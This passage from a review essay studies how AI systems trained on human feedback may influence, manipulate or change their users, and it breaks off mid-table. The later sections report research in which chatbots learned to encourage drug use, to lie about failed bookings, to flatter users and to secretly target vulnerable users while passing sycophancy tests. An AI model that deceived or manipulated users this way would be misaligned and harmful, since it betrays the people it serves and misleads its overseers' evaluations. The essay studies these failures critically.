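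Neither paper deals with an evaluator whose beliefs change permanently. Lang and colleagues assume a fixed reward function and a "stateless" evaluator, who judges the hundredth log just as they judged the first. A real evaluator who has read ninety-nine clean logs may have become more trusting, partly because of the assistant's earlier behaviour. Lang and colleagues contrast their model with one by Kausik and colleagues, in which the evaluator's choices depend on a hidden state that changes over time, like a mood.

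### When to give advice

An assistant that is always right can still lose its user's attention. In *When not to help*, Mark Steyvers and Lukas Mayer give the example of a car that warns of collisions every time the driver parks in their own garage, until the driver stops listening. They model the timing of advice as a POMDP whose state has four parts:

- c, whether the situation is familiar or unfamiliar to the person
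- y, whether the person's decision is correct
- z, whether the person follows the advice
- θ, the person's engagement, between 0 and 1

At each step, the system either gives advice or stays silent. It sees c and y but not z or θ. The advice is always correct, and the person follows it with probability θ. Otherwise they decide alone, and are right with probability α_H in familiar situations and α_L in unfamiliar ones. The system earns 1 for each correct decision and 0 for each mistake.

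Engagement changes depending on whether advice was needed. The parameter η sets how quickly it changes, and the last column shows the new value when θ is 0.5 and η is 0.3.

| What happens | New engagement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice given, but the person would have been right anyway | θ(1 − η) | 0.35 |
| Advice given, and it prevents a mistake | θ + (1 − θ)η | 0.65 |
| Advice given, but the person ignores it and makes a mistake | θ + (1 − θ)η | 0.65 |
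| No advice, and the person is right | θ | 0.50 |
| No advice, and the person makes a mistake | θ + (1 − θ)η | 0.65 |

Steyvers and Mayer simulated 100 decisions, with the situation switching between familiar and unfamiliar every 20 steps. The simulated person was always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Under the planned policy, 91% of decisions were correct, compared with 85% under constant advice and 77% with no advice. The policy gave no advice in familiar situations, so the person was still listening when the situation became unfamiliar. With the same parameters but random switching, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, an advantage of only three points over constant advice. Steyvers and Mayer haven't yet tested the engagement rule on people.

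Engagement rises when the system lets someone fail, as the last row of the table shows, but it rises by just as much when the system prevents the same mistake. Even if the planner could predict the mistake with certainty, it would gain nothing by letting the person fail. Engagement would be 0.65 either way, and giving advice would also offer a chance of a correct decision.

However, the planner usually doesn't know what is coming. Suppose the person is right 90% of the time in familiar situations and engagement is 0.5.

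| | Chance of a correct decision now | Expected engagement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Give advice | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 | 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.38 |
| Stay silent | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.515 |

Withholding advice reduces the chance of a correct decision by 5 percentage points now, but leaves the person more likely to listen later. In Steyvers and Mayer's simulations with this level of skill, the best policy gave advice only half the time, presumably in the unfamiliar situations, so it allowed some mistakes that advice could have prevented. When the person was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best policy always gave advice.

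So the planner allows some mistakes to avoid giving redundant advice, but it doesn't seek mistakes out. This assumes that people can tell what they would have done without the advice. A driver who brakes at a warning may never learn whether they would have stopped anyway. If people took every successful warning for a redundant one, advising them before a mistake they were certain to make would leave engagement at 0.35 when they followed the advice and 0.65 when they ignored it, or 0.5 on average. Letting them fail would leave it at 0.65. The planner would then have a reason to let people fail, so that they would value its advice more. The assumption is worth testing before anyone builds such a system for cars or hospitals.

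Holding the goal fixed also doesn't remove the influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because the best policy makes the person's engagement develop differently than it would without any advice. The change seems harmless here because the person presumably wants to make correct decisions whether or not they are paying attention.

### Teaching people to do without help

In Steyvers and Mayer's model, people never get better at the task. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) models how people learn. In it, a robot works with a person who has a mistaken idea of how the robot moves. The state is (x, θ_H), where x is the physical state and θ_H is the person's internal model, such as their estimate of the robot's inertia. The person chooses roughly the best action according to θ_H, then updates θ_H after seeing what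 happens.

Nobody knows the exact rule by which people update. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict it from recordings of people learning to control a robot. The network can't see θ_H, so training adjusts it until the internal models it predicts would explain the people's actions. To make the calculations feasible, they approximated the physics with linear equations and the person's reward with a quadratic one. They then used the network as part of the transition function in the robot's MDP, with this reward:

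r_R = −‖θ_H − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the person's internal model and the truth, θ*. The second penalises the gap between the person's command, u_H, and the command the robot carries out, u.

This can make it worthwhile for a robot to briefly exaggerate its flaws, because the person's belief then improves faster. Suppose a robot arm drifts 3 cm with every movement, the person expects no drift, and each movement shifts their estimate halfway towards what they see. If the robot doesn't intervene, the person sees 3 cm of drift and estimates 1.5 cm, for a squared error of 2.25. If the robot adds 0.6 cm of drift, the person sees 3.6 cm and estimates 1.8 cm. The squared error is then 1.44, and adding the penalty of 0.36 for intervening gives a total of 1.80, which is still lower than 2.25.

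Tian and colleagues saw this in their user study. Participants moved a robot arm around four points on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam, and the software made the arm drift in one direction. Twelve people practised without help to provide the training data. Ten others used the arm with and without teaching, in varying order and with a different drift each time so that they couldn't reuse what they had learned. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first. Participants' commands were closer to the best possible ones with teaching (p = 0.001). The study shows that such teaching can work, but it was small, all the participants had technical backgrounds, and each condition took only about three minutes, so it doesn't show how well the teaching would work for most people.

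This robot's influence is easy to defend because anyone can measure how far the arm drifts. Tian and colleagues also simulated cases in which θ_H was the person's goal or preferences. In one, a person wants to put an object in a tray and hasn't noticed that the tray is too full. In another, the person wants to move the arm straight towards a cup, although grasps tend to fail that way. The robot wasn't rewarded for changing the person's mind. But a robot that planned with a model of human learning put more effort into changing the person's mind early on, because that would leave the robot less work later. A robot that assumed people never change eventually gave up and followed the person's commands.

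Tian and colleagues assume in these cases that the robot knows best, and note that the person's reward could be viewed as fixed, with only their subgoals changing. This is plausible for the trays, since the person presumably wants the object in a tray with room for it. But the equations would be the same if θ* were a political opinion that the designer wanted people to hold. Describing the goal as fixed justifies the robot's influence only if the person has that goal.

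A robot that teaches may also have to let people fail. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach for people learning to race drones in a simulator. The coach mixes the learner's command, a_L, with that of an expert AI pilot, a*:

a = λ a* + (1 − λ) a_L

At each moment, the coach chooses a level of help λ, from 0 (no help) to 1 (full control). The learner wants to fly well with whatever help is available. The coach's reward is how well the learner would fly if all help stopped now. Because their rewards differ, this isn't an assistance game.

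That reward takes a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues trained the coach to increase a simulated learner's skill, θ. The learner is Boltzmann-rational and chooses good actions more reliably as θ rises. Success can raise or lower θ, and is most useful to beginners. Failure can raise θ but never lower it, and teaches skilled learners more than beginners. This coach therefore does have an incentive to let people fail, but that incentive comes from the learning rules the designers wrote. A real beginner who crashes repeatedly might get worse or give up.

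They compared it with a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule and another that intervened only as much as needed to keep the flight safe and on course. Each coach trained 11 people for about 40 minutes, and everyone flew two laps alone before and after the training.

| Coach | Average reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to build skill | 27.9% | 3.52 |
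| Help fades on a schedule | 11.3% | 2.00 |
| Minimal intervention | 6.2% | 1.11 |

The first group improved significantly on both measures. But the differences between the first group and the others were not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.09 to 0.16, so it would take a larger study to show that this coach is better than the other two. No group practised without a coach, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from 40 minutes of flying. The test laps came straight after training, so they don't show whether the skill lasted.

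The learner in this model wants a good lap now, while the coach tries to improve their later laps. Someone who signs up for lessons has probably agreed to that. Wang and colleagues suggest extending their approach to coding assistants, but a user who asks for help fixing their code may only want working code. An assistant that let them struggle in order to build their skills would be overriding the request. The designer of such an assistant would again have to choose between what the user wants now and what they might later appreciate.

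## What the models assume about human feedback

Carroll and colleagues write down exact scores for both versions of Bob. A company that wanted to use their model would have to learn both such scores and how people change from people's feedback. But someone's feedback can differ from month to month for many reasons besides a change in what they want.

### What counts as a changed preference

For Carroll and colleagues, a person's reward function is whatever the best available learning method, L, returns for them in their present cognitive state:

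R_θ = L(feedback from the person while in state θ)

The result depends on L as well as on the person. Most methods assume that people are Boltzmann-rational and fully informed. If Alice gives consistently different answers on two evenings, and developers fit a reward function to each evening, such a method can explain the difference only as a new reward function. Yet there may be a simpler explanation:

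| Source of the difference | What Alice does on the second evening | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Turns down every dish | She has just eaten |
| Mood | Gives a health reminder a much lower rating | She has had a bad day at work |
| Bias | Says she would pay twice as much for the same wine | She has just seen a large, irrelevant number |
| False belief | Orders fries with everything | She misread her blood tests |

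Carroll and colleagues would generally exclude mood, satiation and false beliefs, but only if L can separate them from preferences. If a better method accounted for when Alice last ate, one of her apparent versions would disappear.

This makes the definition practical, since nobody has to settle what a preference is before collecting data. But it also makes the number of versions of Alice depend partly on the state of technology. That matters because the alignment objectives treat each version as a judge. If hungry Alice and full Alice count as separate versions, ParetoUD gives each a veto. Under real-time reward, an assistant could gain by keeping Alice in whichever mood makes her ratings highest.

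### Learning every version of a person

Even with a good method, developers can't ask Bob the conspiracy theorist what he wants before Bob becomes one. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking other people who are already conspiracy theorists. Their Algorithm 1 needs a large group of people in known cognitive states and a set of recorded interactions. It works as follows:

1. List every cognitive state θ that someone in the group is in.
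2. For each θ, pool the feedback from everyone in that state and learn one reward function, R̂_θ.
3. Use the recorded interactions to estimate the transition function, T̂.

The simplest way to do the last step is to count. If natural users in the records saw a conspiracy theory 50 times and became believers 40 of those times, the estimated chance of conversion is 0.8. The three steps together produce a complete DR-MDP.

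Carroll and colleagues offer this only as a high-level approach, and it relies on strong assumptions. One is that developers can observe each person's cognitive state. Suppose they guess it from viewing histories, and 40% of the people they label natural are in fact believers. Using the scores from Bob's case, the average scores in this group are:

Conspiracy theories: 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20
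Inaction: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34

The developers would conclude that natural users want conspiracy theories. They could instead infer the hidden states, as the 2022 study of recommender systems did using a known formula for how users choose. Without observed states or such a formula, the developers would have to use the same feedback to work out both which group each user is in and what each group wants.

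The models also assume that people in the same cognitive state share a reward function and change in the same way. If some believers find conspiracy theories thrilling and others find them frightening, a single reward function fitted to both groups may describe neither. Pooling people's data can also misrepresent how they change. Suppose one conspiracy theory permanently converts half of all users, while the other half are immune. In the pooled data, everyone appears to have a 50% chance of conversion each time. A model based on these data predicts that three conspiracy theories will convert 87.5% of users, but the true figure is still 50%. A system that planned with this model might keep trying to convert someone who will never change.

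Developers could divide people into finer groups, but this makes it harder to meet the remaining assumption, that the data cover every cognitive state and every transition. With 1,000 states of the world, 50 cognitive states and 20 actions, there are a million combinations to observe. Some would be missing from any records because past systems never took the relevant actions. To find out what a new kind of persuasive message does to people, a company would have to show it to some of them, which could cause the harm it is trying to predict. If a new system could bring about a state of mind that nobody has yet been in, developers could not get feedback beforehand from anyone who had experienced it.

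### Following one person over time

If people differ too much to pool, developers can follow one person and give older answers less weight. When they fit a reward model, they multiply the loss from each comparison by a factor γ for every month of its age:

Loss = − Σ_i γ^(age of comparison i) × log P_i

Here P_i is the probability the model gives to the option the person chose. Suppose again that Alice chose salad ten times in January and the burger ten times in June. With equal weights, the best fit gives each food a probability of 0.5. With γ = 0.8, each January comparison counts for 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the ten together count for about 3.3. The best fit in June gives the burger a probability of 10 / 13.3, or about 0.75. Developers can use the same weights in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

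These weights suit preferences that drift steadily and don't return to where they were. If Alice's tastes changed overnight after a diagnosis, it would be better to discard everything before that date. If she goes back to salad every January, last January's answers are the most useful, but a year later they count for only 0.07 each. Faster forgetting also leaves less evidence. If Alice makes one comparison a month and γ is 0.8, their total weight never exceeds that of five new comparisons, however many years she uses the assistant.

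The weighting also does not account for why her answers changed. The assistant may have persuaded her to choose burgers, or she may have made all ten June comparisons on one evening when she was hungry.

### Preferences or mistakes

The remaining problem is more basic, because even one person's behaviour at one time can fit many different preferences. Suppose that on Sundays, when Alice plans her week, she always chooses salad for Wednesday. On Wednesday evenings, she always orders a burger. All of these explanations fit:

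| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Salad | Plans well, but gives in to temptation in the evening |
| A burger | Chooses well in the evening, but misjudges her tastes when planning |
| Whatever she chooses each time | Always picks what she wants most |
| Nothing in particular | Follows fixed habits |
| The opposite of whatever she chooses | Always picks what she wants least |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner represents all the person's rationality and biases, and turns the reward function into a policy. An explanation fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Their theorem is:

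For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

A planner p that ignores R and always returns π fits Alice's behaviour whatever R is, so her behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person for longer wouldn't resolve the ambiguity about their rewards. Other kinds of ambiguity in learning rewards are less serious. Some are harmless when the reward function is fixed, such as not knowing whether a constant has been added to it. Developers can remove others by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments.

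When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, the last three explanations in the table are very simple. Given a program that reproduces Alice's behaviour, a few more lines can define a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else.

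We can't even distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. If a planner p and a reward function R explain Alice's behaviour, then so do −R and −p, where −p is the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before using it as p would. The two minus signs cancel, and the reversed explanation is only slightly longer than the original.

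A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program than these, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of their planners would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim informally and state it as a conjecture. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer was the shortest.

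Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what the paper calls normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI can't learn these assumptions from observation alone, so developers have to build them in. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. A less rigid method starts with a planner that is close to Boltzmann-rational and adjusts it to fit the person's systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try, but Carroll and colleagues think that learning biases and rewards together looks hard even under favourable assumptions.

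Knowing how someone reached a decision could help too. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player holds a hand that loses only to one unlikely combination. Her opponent acts very confidently, and she bets against him. She may want money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. If she were a computer program, we could check whether it based the bet on the cards or on his behaviour. But we would have to know what its variables stood for, which is much harder to find out for a human brain.

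Few people would take the last three explanations of Alice's dinners seriously, so the theorem may be less decisive against learning preferences from behaviour alone than it seems. Choosing between the first two is harder, because sensible people disagree about whether her plans or her impulses show what she wants. Developers could ask her, but they would still have to decide how much to trust her answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

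The same ambiguity affects how a system interprets its own influence. If a system persuades Bob to spend his evenings on a mobile game, he may now want to play it, or he may still want what he wanted before but no longer act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system unsure which is true can have a reason to influence him. Suppose leaving Bob alone is worth 10, and a life with the game is worth 100 if he now wants to play but 9 if his preferences haven't changed. If the system thinks there is a 5% chance that he would want to play, the expected value of persuading him is 13.55, which is higher than that of leaving him alone.

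Leave him alone: 10
Persuade him to play: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55

The system persuades Bob, although by its own estimate his new enthusiasm is almost certainly not what he really wants. If Bob was irrational to begin with, the system has an incentive to interfere even without this uncertainty, because it could take over his choices and satisfy his original preferences better than he does. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

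### How the question changes the answer

If developers have to assume something about how people choose, they could try to make people choose that way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple computer game in which players drive a van around a grid. Players lose 1 point for an ordinary move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and they earn 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. The researchers taught people these values, then showed them pairs of short paths and asked them to choose one from each pair.

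They wanted the choices to follow one of two rules. The usual assumption in RLHF is that people compare the points each path has already earned. An alternative is that they compare regret, which here means how far a path falls short of the best possible play. Suppose two paths start in the same place and take three moves each:

| | Score so far | Most the van can still earn | Best possible final score |
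|---|---|---|---|
| Detour that collects two coins | −1 | 43 | 42 |
| Straight towards the destination | −3 | 47 | 44 |

Someone who follows the score so far should choose the detour, and someone who follows regret should choose the direct path. In either case the gap is 2 points, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives that choice a probability of 0.88. If people choose the direct path but developers assume they are following the score so far, the developers will misread the choice. Both paths take the same number of moves, so under that assumption the only explanation is that people dislike coins.

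Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of influencing people's choices and compared each with a control group. The table shows whether the choices moved closer to the intended rule.

| What the researchers did | People in each group | Score so far | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant values for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people the rule | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
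| Taught people the rule, then used a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear effect |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other participants answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes significantly shifted people's choices.

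The effect of a question can be hard to predict. In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would judge each path by how well it had turned out, including any luck in the tunnels. The question didn't shift answers significantly towards that rule, but it did shift them significantly towards regret.

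The teaching results are less impressive than they look. After the lessons, the researchers asked people which path had the highest score so far, or the highest "biggest possible final score". These are factual questions about the game, so the answers show that people had learned a calculation. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people who learned to use the score so far rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who learned the regret rule. Someone can therefore give consistent, well-fitting answers while doubting the rule behind them.

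The groups were also small. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the first teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the first question experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, so the results may not apply to less careful workers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that the two rules are usually equivalent when people rate single answers from a language model. They expect their methods to matter more for longer tasks.

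Better-fitting answers often produced better reward functions. Reward functions learned from people who had been taught the regret rule led to near-optimal play more often than those from the control group. Teaching people to use the score so far made the results worse in the original game but better in the different game. The researchers attribute the poor result to a known difficulty in recovering rewards from scores over short paths.

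The wording changed people's answers while their goal stayed the same, which matters when the person being modelled can change. The researchers could be fairly confident that the goal stayed the same because they had taught everyone the same scoring rules. Alice has no such rules for her dinners. If her assistant asked in January which dinner she preferred, and in June which dinner reflected better decision-making, her answers might differ only because the questions did. Under the working definition, the questions are part of L, so developers who want to measure a change in Alice have to keep them the same. Even then, the same words might mean something different to her by June.

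People may also adjust their answers because they know a system will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they thought it should have. Such answers may reflect how someone wants a system to behave rather than what that person would choose for themselves.

### What complete data would leave open

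Even if developers solved all these problems and learned every version's scores and every transition exactly, they would get the same table for Bob as for Diana and her AI personal trainer. No general rule based on that table could favour natural Bob in one case and energised Diana in the other. Carroll and colleagues argue that even the true reward function for each cognitive state could have the same values in both cases, especially if scores from different people, or different versions of one person, aren't on a common scale.

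Suppose developers also tested people's factual beliefs and found that Bob's accuracy fell from 90% to 50% when he became a conspiracy theorist, while Diana's stayed at 90% whether she was tired or energised. If they followed the preferences a person has when better informed, they would choose those of natural Bob, but they would still have no way to choose between Diana's. They could then ask her each morning whether she was glad of the previous evening's nudge. If she said yes nine times out of ten, that would seem a good reason to keep nudging her. But she would be answering after exercise and a night's sleep, and the trainer would be using her answers to overrule her on evenings when she is tired and wants to be left alone. To justify that, somebody has to decide that Diana judges her evenings better the next morning than she does at the time.

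## Whether systems trained on feedback change people

Bob, Derek and Diana are invented, and Carroll and colleagues chose the rules by which they change. The examples describe a real danger only if three separate claims are true: training rewards influence on people, systems discover the influence that earns the reward, and the changes in people last long enough to matter. It is easy to take evidence for one claim as evidence for all three.

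In a DR-MDP, people's ratings are evidence about R_θ, the reward that someone in a particular cognitive state gives at one moment. Evidence about the transition function T has to come from comparing people who used a system with similar people who used a different one or none. The model assumes that training finds the best policy, so whether it does is a separate question.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

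*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to manipulate people for good ratings. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then used KTO, a training method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, to make well-rated replies more likely. They repeated these steps until the ratings stopped rising.

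| Situation | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about an error | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
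| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues picked situations in which they expected this to happen and told the simulators how to rate, so training rewarded influence by design. The experiment shows that a simple training method can produce the rewarded behaviour even when the model starts out avoiding it.

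It shows much less about how people change. In the drug and political conversations, the chatbot gives one reply and the user rates it, so only R_θ matters. The undecided user's case is closer to Bob's, because the chatbot affects what the user does and the user's experience then raises later ratings. But the researchers wrote the rule linking experience to ratings themselves, and they call the set-up unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce much more harm than it did with one or two steps.

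Most real users wouldn't reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers also trained a chatbot on a population in which only 2% did. Suppose a reply earns 1 if it pleases the user and 0 otherwise:

Honest advice for everyone: 0.98
Encouragement for everyone: 0.02
Encouragement only for the 2%: 1.00

Targeting the 2% earns slightly more reward than honesty, and the chatbot learned to do it. It identified these users from clues in their backgrounds and behaved well with everyone else. In effect, it learned to recognise and exploit θ without having to change it.

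The remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in existing safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the chatbot lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

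Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often didn't detect the damage. With 2% of users susceptible, the chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data could improve the scores while the chatbot kept encouraging drug use. Such misleading scores are worse than having no test, because they would reassure the developers.

No real people took part. Williams and colleagues say an experiment with real people would be costly and might be unethical. They point instead to work by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which language models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

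### What real users reward

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a similar reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

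OpenAI's usual checks on the GPT-4o update had looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

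This is better evidence than a simulation would be that users reward agreement and that a deployed model can learn to provide it. However, several things changed at once, and OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The episode is evidence about R_θ but not about T, since OpenAI reports no measurements of whether users changed. A flattering chatbot may even leave people unchanged. If it agrees with a conspiracy theorist who would otherwise have had doubts, the result is closer to reward lock-in than to conversion.

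*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the problem builds up. The reward model learns from human ratings that agreement scores well, and training then amplifies whatever scores well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the amount of amplification as depending on how hard training selects for reward. For example, suppose 20% of a model's draft answers endorse a user's false belief, and the reward model always scores these drafts highest. If the system writes several drafts and keeps the best, the share of answers that endorse the belief is 1 − 0.8ᴺ for N drafts:

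1 draft: 20%
4 drafts: 59%
16 drafts: 97%

Other developers have since trained on real users' reactions and seen cruder failures. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love Reactions" from its users. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the developers gave users' reactions a moderate weight, and to 2.8% when they gave them a heavy one. The version with the heavy weight sometimes said goodbye over and over. A likely reason, given in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), is that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. CharacterFlywheel's developers concluded that models of user ratings were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, and now use them only to help rank candidate answers.

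Saying goodbye often is much less harmful than encouraging drug use, but these developers looked at totals across all users, which would probably not reveal a chatbot that misbehaved with 2% of them. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) suggests predicting several user behaviours over different periods, instead of a single reaction. Developers could then see which behaviour a system was exploiting and penalise the system for it. This might reveal replies that please people today but put them off next week, although someone would still have to decide which behaviours are good signs.

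The largest study of what people approve of is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. It analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which someone handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a user's theory that the government was persecuting them. In about 1 in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. The potential for at least one of the three problems was moderate or severe in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

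The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. This fits what the models predict about R_θ, since someone who has come to believe a falsehood may approve of the conversation that persuaded them. Treating RLHF as a final reward objective has the same weakness. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or moral verdicts in ways that conflicted with their own values, probably because many of them said they regretted it.

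But the data can't show how often Claude changed anyone. People who already suspect a plot are more likely to ask a chatbot about it, and Sharma and colleagues found that users usually sought validation and built on it themselves. To estimate T, the researchers would need to know what the same people would have believed without Claude. They also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. Problematic conversations became more common in the rated data during 2025, but this could reflect changes in Claude, in its users, or in which users left ratings.

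The labels are also approximate. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned them, and over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

Experiments that randomly assign people to different systems avoid the bias that arises when people choose their own. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, whose behaviour ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

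| Outcome | Difference for warm versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was, over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
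| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The month of use changed what people wanted, so this study is evidence about T. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the warm versions had not significantly changed how much they wanted AI companionship. The effect seems to require repeated conversations. Kirk and colleagues took their final measurements at the end of the four weeks, so how long the effect lasts is unknown.

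The study also shows that R_θ changes with use. The warm versions lost some of their appeal, while people gradually came to like the cold ones more. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would overestimate people's later preference for warmth by a factor of nearly three.

The developer's choice of rating also matters. The warm chatbots' advantage in enjoyment shrank over time, while people's sadness at parting rose more steeply with them than with the other chatbots. A company that rewarded its system for making people want to return might therefore favour a version that they were enjoying less. The trial doesn't test whether training would lead to this, because the researchers set the level of warmth themselves.

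Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure alone is not alarming, because 68% wanted it more over the month and 41% liked it less, so about 28% would fall into both groups even if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between versions is more informative, with about one more person showing this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

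The warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional and social health, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out large average effects in either direction. People who discussed personal problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

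All of these comparisons are between chatbots, whereas influence in a DR-MDP is a departure from inaction. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a group closer to inaction. The researchers assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas. The finding in the title concerns T, because flattery changed how people experienced the alternative to the chatbot. If talking to friends comes to feel like more effort, a person may prefer the chatbot even if it hasn't improved. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, so the effect may be weaker in everyday use.

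Most longer studies have had to do without random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But loneliness could also lead people to use the service more, and the study's statistical correction for people who missed the second survey can't establish what caused the decline. The study suggests a transition worth testing but doesn't measure T.

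### Persuasion that mostly fades

Experiments on persuasion have measured change over longer periods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with humans, who ranged from people with no particular skills to world-championship debaters. The experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position out of 100 before and after talking for about 14 minutes. In the fourth, they could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

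The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026. For politics, 2,782 people answered, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Straight after the conversation | At follow-up |
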